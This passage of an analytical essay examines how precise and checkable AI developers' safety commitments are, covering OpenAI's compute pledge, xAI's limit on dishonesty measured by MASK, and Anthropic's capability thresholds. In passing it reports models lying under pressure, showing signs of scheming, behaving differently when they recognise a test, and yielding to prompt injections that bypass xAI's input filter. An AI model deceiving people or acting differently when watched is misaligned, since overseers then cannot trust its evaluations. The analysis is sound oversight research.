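A third way companies keep their commitments flexible is to measure risk against competitors. Meta's threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold, however dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals use weaker safeguards. That concern is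 valid, but if every company measures itself against the others, each can truthfully claim to add little risk while the total keeps rising, and outsiders have no fixed baseline for judging any of them.

### Two revisions

The wording of a framework can also weaken over time. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, from August, xAI says only that it "may" give such experts access to fuller versions of its publications. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but the final wording is "we may notify".

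The final version also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. SaferAI reports that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, scored above those thresholds on cyberattack evaluations. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but someone who read only the final version would not learn that the model had exceeded thresholds xAI proposed five months before releasing it.

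One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, the test was whether progress was accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 drops both the number and the dates, and refers only to "historical rates". Two experts with the same data could probably have agreed on whether the rate of progress had doubled since 2020–2024, but they could now disagree about which period to use as the baseline.

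The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach, but the companies promised to explain any changes and their reasons publicly. SaferAI found that both companies had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification. If so, they broke a promise that has no number or date, and outsiders could tell by checking for published reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, it gave extensive reasons, so it kept the Seoul promise to explain changes even though it dropped the promise to pause.

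### Written commitments and actual practice

SaferAI scores companies only on what they have written in their frameworks, and deliberately excludes other documents such as research papers and the reports published with new models. A company with strong internal practices but a thin framework therefore scores too low, while one that makes detailed promises and ignores them scores too high. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

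They also score whether a company describes a process, not how good that process is. Meta has the second-highest score for analysing and evaluating risks (27%), partly because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. The Future of Life Institute praised Meta for basing its thresholds on outcomes but thinks the company has set its trigger for mitigation too high. Both assessments can be right, because a company can score relatively well for describing its process and still plan to act too late.

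This difference in method helps explain why rankings disagree. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute, which looks at a much wider range of evidence, grades Google DeepMind clearly higher. Neither ranking is strong enough evidence to show which company is "safer", and SaferAI's is the weaker of the two for that purpose.

The scoring leaves room for judgement. A criterion earns 25% if a company has "partially addressed" it and 50% if the company has "moderately addressed" it. Wang and colleagues had two people score every White House indicator separately, so they could report how often the two agreed. At SaferAI, one researcher made the first scores for three of the groups and another for the fourth, and two more then reviewed them. This process doesn't show how often two independent readers would have agreed. SaferAI does publish its reasons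 for every score, so a company that objects can point to a passage it thinks the researchers misread.

SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed, so its scores, like those for the White House commitments, could serve as a baseline. But they would track only changes in the frameworks' text, which a company could rewrite quickly.

### The defence that the science is young

The Seoul signatories justified their freedom to change course by citing "the evolving state of the science", and this defence has some merit. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when its best public model was GPT-4. Within about a year, as Pistillo notes, the company's newer models had shown signs of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. The framework did not cover scheming. If OpenAI had bound itself to the framework's list of risks for five years, it could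 have kept its commitment while ignoring a new danger.

Committing to numbers too early can do similar damage. A company that promises to run a particular test may keep running it even once every new model passes easily, because dropping it would look like a retreat. SaferAI also concedes that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the older industries it borrows from took decades to develop their practices.

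But the defence explains some gaps better than others. In analysing and evaluating risks, even the composite of best practices scores only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do much of this work. In governance, the composite scores 75% and the median company 20%, so methods exist that most companies haven't adopted, or at least haven't written down. Only G42 of the twelve companies has a dedicated management committee for these risks. Seven, including OpenAI and Meta, score 0% for internal audit, although banks and airlines have long used it and a company could appoint an auditor without any breakthrough in AI evaluation.

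Pistillo proposes a way to make thresholds more precise while still allowing them to change. Standards bodies would draw up a shared list of *precursory capabilities*, the simpler abilities a model needs before it can do something very dangerous, and companies would adopt the list by reference in their frameworks. Standards bodies could update the list for everyone as the science improved, and no company could quietly relax a threshold that its own model was about to cross. The list would also give outsiders several earlier points at which to check a model's progress toward a dangerous capability, instead of one distant threshold. However, agreeing on the list would take time, and the governments that set out in Seoul to develop shared thresholds missed their date.

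## Two promises with numbers: OpenAI's compute share and xAI's honesty rate

Two developers have made safety commitments that include numbers, which most such commitments lack. In 2023 OpenAI promised a percentage of its computing power to one research problem over four years, and in 2025 xAI set a maximum rate at which its models may lie on a public test. Outsiders still cannot easily follow either commitment, which suggests that a number alone is not enough.

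### A fifth of a fixed amount

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is computing power, which for an AI company mostly means specialised chips and the time to run them.

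The words "to date" mean that the share is calculated from the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left them out and reported that the work would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. That wording turns a fixed amount into one that grows with the company.

The sentence also doesn't specify how the 20% would be spread over the four years. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

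Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, and its total doubled every year. The second and third columns of figures below are based on the wording of the pledge, and the last column is based on the newspaper's wording.

| Year | OpenAI's total | 20% of the 2023 base each year | 5% of the 2023 base each year | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20% of total) | 5 (5% of total) | 20 |
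| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 160 |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 300 |

In this example, OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise by spending 20 units on the problem over four years, while someone who had read the newspaper would have expected 300.

A company can honestly promise a share of a fixed base, because it already has what it is promising. A fifth of all the compute OpenAI had secured was also a lot for a single research problem. But the announcement didn't include the size of the base, so outsiders couldn't tell how much compute the problem would get.

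### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after its leaders, cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. It told the remaining members, about 25 people, that they would be given other work. On 21 May Kahn reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20%. The team got a much smaller amount from the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more.

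Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, had answered his criticism by thanking him and describing an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development. The parts of their answer that Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

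Kahn's sources were anonymous, but their account of the team's budget is probably true. They agreed with one another and with Leike that the team was short of compute, and OpenAI had the records to refute them if they were wrong. However, the article has no figure for how much compute the team received.

It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the promise as written. The company pledged the compute to a problem, not a team, and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done outside the Superalignment team. The four years also run until July 2027, so it could claim that most of the compute is still to come. Neither defence is very convincing, since the same announcement presents the new team as OpenAI's main research bet on the problem. But even an auditor with full access to OpenAI's records would have to decide which projects count and which year's shortfall is a breach,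 and the pledge gives no guidance on either.

OpenAI could have settled these questions in a few lines by listing the kinds of project that count, setting a minimum for each year, and having an auditor publish the percentage delivered. It would not have had to reveal how many chips it owned.

Compute is also only an input, so delivering all of it would not have shown that alignment research was advancing. The announcement did set an objective for the research, to solve the core technical challenges within the same four years. According to a footnote, solving them includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that they have been solved. This test has no number, and people could argue about how much of the community must agree. But it may be easier to apply than the 20%, because anyone can ask the researchers in July 2027, whereas only OpenAI can measure its compute.

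### OpenAI's goals for capability

OpenAI also has dated goals for what its systems can do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026. It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

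The intern goal is not much more precise than the compute pledge. Its definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it can have. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is compatible with "human direction", but a stricter judge might not have decided that the system met the goal. OpenAI is the only judge of whether it has met either commitment.

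The main difference is that OpenAI published a result for its capability goal. It has an obvious reason to, since a company can sell a more capable system, but reporting how much compute it spent on alignment brings in few customers. Developers can also publish dated goals for safety work, as Anthropic has done.

OpenAI's dates also seem to conflict. In 2023 it planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use it to solve alignment. If that plan requires something like the automated researcher OpenAI now expects by March 2028, the researcher will arrive about eight months after the deadline for solving alignment.

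### xAI's limit on lying

xAI chose a number for how its models behave, which is closer to the danger than a budget. It was late in publishing it. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version within three months, but the final version came out after six, on 20 August. In that version, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deploying a system that its dishonesty rate be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

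MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions. According to *The MASK Benchmark*, 1,000 of its scenarios are public. The tester first pressures the model to lie, for example by telling it to write for a tobacco company and asking whether smoking causes cancer. The tester then asks about the same fact without the pressure, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. A model that denies under pressure that smoking is dangerous has lied if it believes otherwise, but is only mistaken if it sincerely believes smoking is harmless.

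xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines the rate as the share of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. A model that dodges a question, or has no stable belief about it, therefore counts as not having lied. This is a reasonable definition of lying, but it means a model can improve its score by becoming evasive.

Within weeks, the AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the 50% limit is far too high and that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. The second objection is more serious. A model behaves badly if it writes misleading copy for a tobacco company because a customer told it to, but that is very different from deceiving its developers to escape their control.

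### Scores against the limit

xAI has reported MASK results for most of its main models since then. The table also includes two results for Grok 4 Fast from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its catalogue of models, and one for Grok Code Fast 1 from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

| Model | Published | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
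| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

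Grok Code Fast 1 was well over the limit, and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. xAI defended the release by saying that the model is for coding. That may be a good reason not to worry much about it, but the framework has no exception for coding models. Unlike with OpenAI's pledge, outsiders could therefore identify a breach within days, without a leak or an audit, by comparing two documents xAI had published.

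Grok 4 Fast is a less clear case. It passes if it reasons before answering and fails if it doesn't. Users can choose either mode, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) advertises the option to skip reasoning for speed. The framework doesn't specify which mode has to pass. Microsoft's page recommends turning reasoning on and telling the model to be honest, which leaves the customer to bring the model under the limit.

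xAI's other numerical limit has a similar gap. The framework requires models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. With Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter, which is supposed to block such questions, missed 3% of those about biology and none of those about chemistry. When the testers added a prompt injection, which is text designed to get past the safeguards, it missed 20% and 12%. If these questions are the ones the limit refers to, the model passes against people who ask directly and fails against people who try a known trick. The second group is surely the more dangerous, but the framework doesn't settle which result counts.

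### What one in two hides

If one model lied on 49% of the questions and its successor on 10%, that would be a large improvement, but both would pass, and a reader who saw only "pass" would not know about it. A developer could also let its models' rate of lying rise from 10% to 49% without missing its target.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale when Grok 4 scored 43% and Grok 4.1, with reasoning, scored 49%. xAI wrote in the card for Grok 4.1 that training the model to be honest reduces how often it lies. This can be true compared with the same model before that training, but Grok 4.1 still scored worse than Grok 4, and both scores were within the limit. Readers can see the difference only because xAI also published the scores.

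A score close to the limit is also uncertain. If a model lies on a share *p* of a test's *n* questions, the standard error, which is how much the result would typically vary from one random set of questions to another, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Grok 4.1 lied on 49% of 1,000 questions, so its standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 45.9% to 52.1%, so the model could still lie on more than half of all questions of this kind. To be reasonably sure that a model is under the limit, xAI would need a score below about 47%.

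The error can also work in a developer's favour. A model that would lie on 51% of all such questions has about a one in four chance of scoring below 50% on a random set of 1,000. If the developer tries three separate sets and reports the best result, the chance of reporting a score below 50% rises to more than half. A limit therefore needs a margin for error and a rule about how many questions to use and how many attempts to allow.

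These calculations treat the questions as a random sample, but people wrote them, and many probably resemble one another. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, but still far too small to explain a fall from 49% to 10%. The rise from 43% to 49% is also bigger than chance would usually produce, if xAI tested both models in the same way.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships in the economy tended to break down when governments relied on them for control. The law also applies to the Chinese insurance customers who put their phones in electronic cradles to collect steps.

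A developer can lower its model's MASK score by training the model to be honest in general, which is the purpose of the test. It can also do so by training on questions that closely resemble the public ones, teaching the model to evade questions, or adding an instruction to be honest. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that such an instruction improved honesty by about 12%, although the models still lied in many cases. The improvement disappears if customers remove the instruction.

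A developer can also change the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK and compares it with 43% for Grok 4. xAI had already published the 43% figure, and it doesn't make clear whether it retested Grok 4 on the modified version. If it didn't, nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the drop comes from the new model and how much from the modified test.

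xAI made a larger change in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which used MASK-Rectified. This version no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. There is a good argument for this, since an actor who plays a liar isn't lying. But MASK often pressures the model to lie by giving it a job to do for somebody, so the new rule could excuse many of the answers that the original test was designed to catch. The drop from 27% to 0.67% is hard to interpret because the grading changed at the same time. xAI could have cleared this up by regrading Grok 4's answers under the new rule.

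xAI did use the same test for its next model. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the rate rises from 0.67% to 1.90%, almost three times as high. It is still tiny in absolute terms, and it may be due to chance. If each model answered 1,000 questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but with 300 it would be quite plausible. xAI doesn't give the number. It probably wasn't a single run of 1,000, because 0.67% of 1,000 is 6.7 questions.

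Outsiders also have to trust that the company calculated its numbers correctly. xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after publishing it, and the corrections included the MASK results. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admitted that earlier cards had misreported a different test, which measures how often its models refuse harmful requests. It had used only the English prompts from a multilingual set. xAI deserves credit for disclosing both errors, which outsiders would have had trouble finding.

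### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A score can also improve without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) gave many models both safety benchmarks and ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined the ordinary tests into a single score for general capability and checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A more capable model has learned more facts, so it repeats fewer misconceptions. A company that promised to raise its TruthfulQA score could have kept the promise just by building the bigger model it already planned to build.

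MASK was partly an answer to this problem, and Ren was also the first author of the paper that introduced it. The benchmark separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs instead of the truth. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* reports that honesty did not improve with size across 30 widely used models, so in this respect MASK was a good choice for xAI.

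But those models date from early 2025, and the relationship may have changed since. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 was more honest than Grok 4 "possibly due to improved instruction-following", which is a general skill that customers pay for. If that is right, part of the improvement is a by-product of making the model more useful. A by-product can still make people safer, but it isn't good evidence that xAI's safety work made progress.

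In another set of tests, xAI found that Grok 4.20 had become more vulnerable to operpointers' instructions that encourage misuse. Given such instructions, the model went along with misuse in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI again attributed the change to better instruction-following. A limit on MASK alone would have shown the improvement in honesty but not the greater vulnerability to misuse.

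### Models that recognise a test

All of these numbers reflect real use only if a model behaves the same way in tests. xAI conceded in its August 2025 framework that a system may change its behaviour, "intentionally or unintentionally", if it can recognise the test environment. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the questions as test questions and answers all of those honestly, but lies on half of the rest. It lies on 20% of the test questions, but lies to its users half the time in the same situations. A developer that lowered its limit from 50% to 25% would still approve this model.

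Nobody knows how large this effect is for Grok. In separate simulated scenarios, xAI found that Grok 4.20's text showed signs of awareness that it was being tested 9% of the time, about as often as its predecessors' did. xAI adds that this doesn't rule out awareness that the text doesn't show. The 9% is better read as a minimum. MASK may be easier to recognise as a test than those scenarios, because its questions are public and can end up in training data.

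This problem affects a numerical commitment more than a process commitment. If xAI had promised only to run MASK and publish the result, a model that recognised the test would not have made the promise any easier to keep. But when a release depends on the score, an inflated score could let xAI release a model that should have failed.

### Whether a poor number is better than none

A defender of numbers can accept all of this and still prefer xAI's limit to a phrase such as "acceptable levels of honesty". The critics at AI Lab Watch could call 50% too high, and point to a model that exceeded it, only because xAI had written the limit down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of twelve companies' frameworks, makes the related argument that an explicit limit on risk gives others a reference point, so they can see when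 a company weakens its standards.

A lax limit can also do harm if people mistake it for a strict one. "Passed its honesty threshold" sounds reassuring to a reader who doesn't know that the threshold was one lie in two. This is a reason to keep the limit and publish it alongside the score, as xAI did.

The defence also assumes that a company will tighten its number once the flaws are known. In August 2025 xAI planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. When xAI (2025) updated its framework at the end of December, it kept both limits, repeated the plan, and added no new thresholds. xAI (2026) replaced the framework on 30 June 2026 with a version that contains neither MASK nor the two limits. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and it will base the final decision on "an overall judgment". The new framework refers to risk tiers but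 doesn't set out their boundaries. Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI described its MASK score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

There are respectable reasons for the change. MASK was a weak guide to catastrophic risk, and a judgement based on several kinds of evidence can be better than one bad test. The new version also borrows its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice. But California law may also have played a part. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are easiest to prove when a framework sets numerical limits, so the law gives companies a reason to remove them. No public evidence shows that this was xAI's motive.

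The removal was at least easy to see because there had been a number to remove, as Stelling and colleagues would predict. xAI could instead have lowered the limit from one in two to one in three without holding back its newest model, since Grok 4.20 had scored 27% on that version of the test in April.

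## Capability thresholds described in words

xAI kept its numerical limit on lying for about ten months, and most developers never set one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks, relies mainly on thresholds that describe something a model might one day be able to do, such as the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic's revisions over nearly three years give a good idea of how hard it is to recognise when a model has reached such a threshold.

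### An event in place of a date

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of misuse causing a catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

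Each level came with safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it had to have world-class experts test the model and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. If its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the safeguards in place, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

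This is an if-then commitment, whose deadline is an event rather than a date. If Anthropic had instead promised to have ASL-3 safeguards by the end of 2026, it could have kept that promise and still been 19 months late, because it turned out to need them in May 2025.

Outsiders can't judge the pace of progress when thresholds are described in words. In 2024, nobody outside Anthropic could tell how close its next model was to ASL-3 or how much work remained on the safeguards, so nobody could warn that the company was falling behind.

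Anthropic did specify a baseline for misuse. It compared the help a model gives with what people could already get from search engines and textbooks. It deliberately excluded other companies' language models, so its baseline, unlike Meta's, didn't change each time a competitor released a dangerous model.

One of the two ASL-3 tests had a number. A model would fail the self-replication test if it succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks overall. This made the test easier to apply, but in October 2024, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would only lead to further testing, because it no longer thought that a model at this level needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reworded the weapons threshold at the same time. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical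 background, such as a science degree, to make and use the weapons. This wording has barely changed since, except that it now covers only chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

### What a promise to test proves

Anthropic also promised to test whether its models had crossed a threshold every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in technique, so it rises both when a company uses more chips and when training becomes more efficient.

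The fourfold interval came with a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to set its warning threshold at the level of ability a model reaches with a sixth of the effective compute at which models become dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units, which puts the threshold at 100. A model that falls just short of the threshold at 99 units must be tested again by 396 units. That test then triggers the warning while the model is still well short of 600.

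This calculation depends on the factor of six, and nobody knew the actual value that the 600 stands for. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed margin, conceding that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large it should be. It kept the fourfold interval, but without a known margin, that interval can't guarantee that a test will come in time.

A promise to test is a process commitment. If a company keeps it, outsiders learn that staff ran some tests at roughly the right time, but not whether the tests were any good. For example, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests. It also said that standard techniques, such as letting a model reason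 step by step, might have slightly improved its models' performance in some tests.

Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. The delay surely did pose minimal risk, but the weak testing is more worrying because it can make a model look less capable than it is.

But only one of the three lapses, a harmless three-day delay, missed a deadline, so an auditor who checked only dates would have missed the weak testing.

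Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. The version it published that day lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That reason is plausible, but a company that can extend its own deadlines can usually avoid missing them.

Some of Anthropic's newer deadlines are easier to check. Since February 2026 it has promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can see whether one has appeared. Another deadline is much weaker, because a slow decision by Anthropic postpones it. If a model that Anthropic uses only internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, the company has to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" this.

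### One threshold in four versions

Anthropic has had particular trouble describing the point at which AI can do AI research. This ability matters because it could speed up progress so much that nobody has time to assess the next model. In 2023 the company only guessed that models at ASL-4 might give a "massive boost" to a malicious AI programme. It has since worded the threshold in several ways.

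| Version | What would cross the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up scaling | A junior employee, or an unspecified rate of scaling |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two tests, as separate thresholds | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
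| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | The staff, or both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI |

The test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) at least referred to a real job. Managers could give a model a new employee's tasks and see how it did, although they might disagree about what counts as "fully" automating the work. Anthropic also set an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Outsiders can test a released model on tasks like these, so the checkpoint was the part of the threshold most useful to them.

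Anthropic's threshold joined two tests with "or", which was a mistake because replacing a junior employee is a much lower bar than dramatically speeding up the whole field. If Anthropic had announced that a model had crossed the threshold, readers wouldn't have known which test it had met. Anthropic solved this by splitting the tests in March 2025.

The February 2026 version undid much of that improvement. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that compressing two years of progress into one was already Anthropic's working definition of the higher threshold, so that threshold stayed roughly where it was and the lower one disappeared. The old policy would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could replace a junior researcher. The same model doesn't cross the research threshold under the new policy.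 A statement that a model hasn't crossed the threshold is therefore less reassuring in 2026 than it was in 2025.

The new wording had a fixed baseline, the pace of AI progress between 2018 and 2024, but Anthropic didn't specify how to measure that progress. The July version replaced the fixed years with a comparison that is harder to apply.

### From 9-fold to 81-fold

"Double the rate of progress" is easy to misread, so Anthropic added a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year, companies use three times as much compute as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth rather than 18-fold.

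More generally, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* a year, the threshold is growth by a factor of *g*² in one year, or two normal years of progress. A year in which it grows by a factor of *G* contains ln *G* / ln *g* normal years of progress.

The result depends heavily on which growth rate counts as normal. Suppose effective compute grows 50-fold in a year. If normal growth is 9-fold a year, that is about 1.8 years of progress, and AI has not crossed the threshold. If normal growth is 6-fold, it is about 2.2 years, and AI has crossed it. Two experts who agree about what happened this year could therefore disagree about whether AI crossed the threshold. With the old wording, they could at least have looked up the same seven years. Google DeepMind created a similar problem when it removed the dates from its own threshold for AI research.

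Anthropic also excluded cases in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold growth a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since 9-fold growth is two triplings instead of one. This does not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace, and a steady trend may continue without accelerating. This is defensible, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

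Even a real doubling counts only if it is plausibly due in large part to automation rather than to more staff or chips. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company deserves credit for admitting this and for keeping a public log of its changes. Readers can see from the log that the wording has changed, but not whether the latest model would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic could tell them by applying both versions to the same model whenever it rewrites a threshold, much as statisticians calculate inflation with both the old and new baskets of goods for a while when they change the basket.

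### Safeguards without proof

Another change in the October 2024 policy was a clear improvement. Anthropic now had to show that a model was well below a threshold or else treat it as having crossed that threshold, so uncertainty led to stronger safeguards. This partly protected against the false negatives that Kasirzadeh warned about, although Anthropic still decided whether its own case was convincing.

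The rule took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic hadn't shown that its models would help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, but it no longer thought it could make a good enough case that they wouldn't. More than nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

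Anthropic may therefore have activated the safeguards because its model had become more dangerous or because its tests had become less able to rule out danger, and outsiders can't tell which from the activation alone. In the same way, if an employer sends home everyone who can't produce a negative flu test, the number of people at home doesn't show how many have flu.

Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks about the weapons covered by its threshold. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public commitment gave them a reason to. If he is right, a threshold without a number or a date led the company to strengthen its safeguards, even though nobody could say whether a model had crossed it. He is not a neutral witness, but he says he isn't sure the work deserved all the effort it received.

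The safeguards had vague wording too. According to Karnofsky, some of Anthropic's staff thought that ASL-3 security should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. They disagreed despite having access to all the evidence, so the wording was too vague to determine whether the standard had been met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, settled the question by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only those working for a state. It argued that few employees could steal the weights and that jailbreaks were the more likely danger. That may be true, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that it had to meet it.

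Anthropic handled the next level similarly. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. This commitment had no number or calendar date, but it was fairly easy to check whether the definition existed by then. In March 2025, two months before activating ASL-3, Anthropic withdrew the promise, saying that dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped in levels. It described some abilities that would need more than ASL-3 safeguards, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

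### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI also uses levels described in words, and in 2026 it applied two of them to its models' cybersecurity risks. In February, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated a model as "High" for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was at the next level, "Critical". Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

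OpenAI applied the High level in February and the Critical level in August, both as precautions, and concluded in September that Critical had been reached. The interval between the two precautionary dates is six months. Counting to September gives seven months, but that measures from a precaution to a conclusion. Neither figure shows when a model actually became able to do what the levels describe.

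Still, outsiders learned more from OpenAI's two announcements about Astra than they would have from one, because they could see when the company began to have doubts, how it responded, and when it reached a decision. The pause in August also shows that a threshold described in words can lead a company to do something costly before anyone has proved that a model crossed it. Developers could make such disclosure routine by reporting one of three results for every threshold: ruled out, not ruled out, or crossed.

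### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

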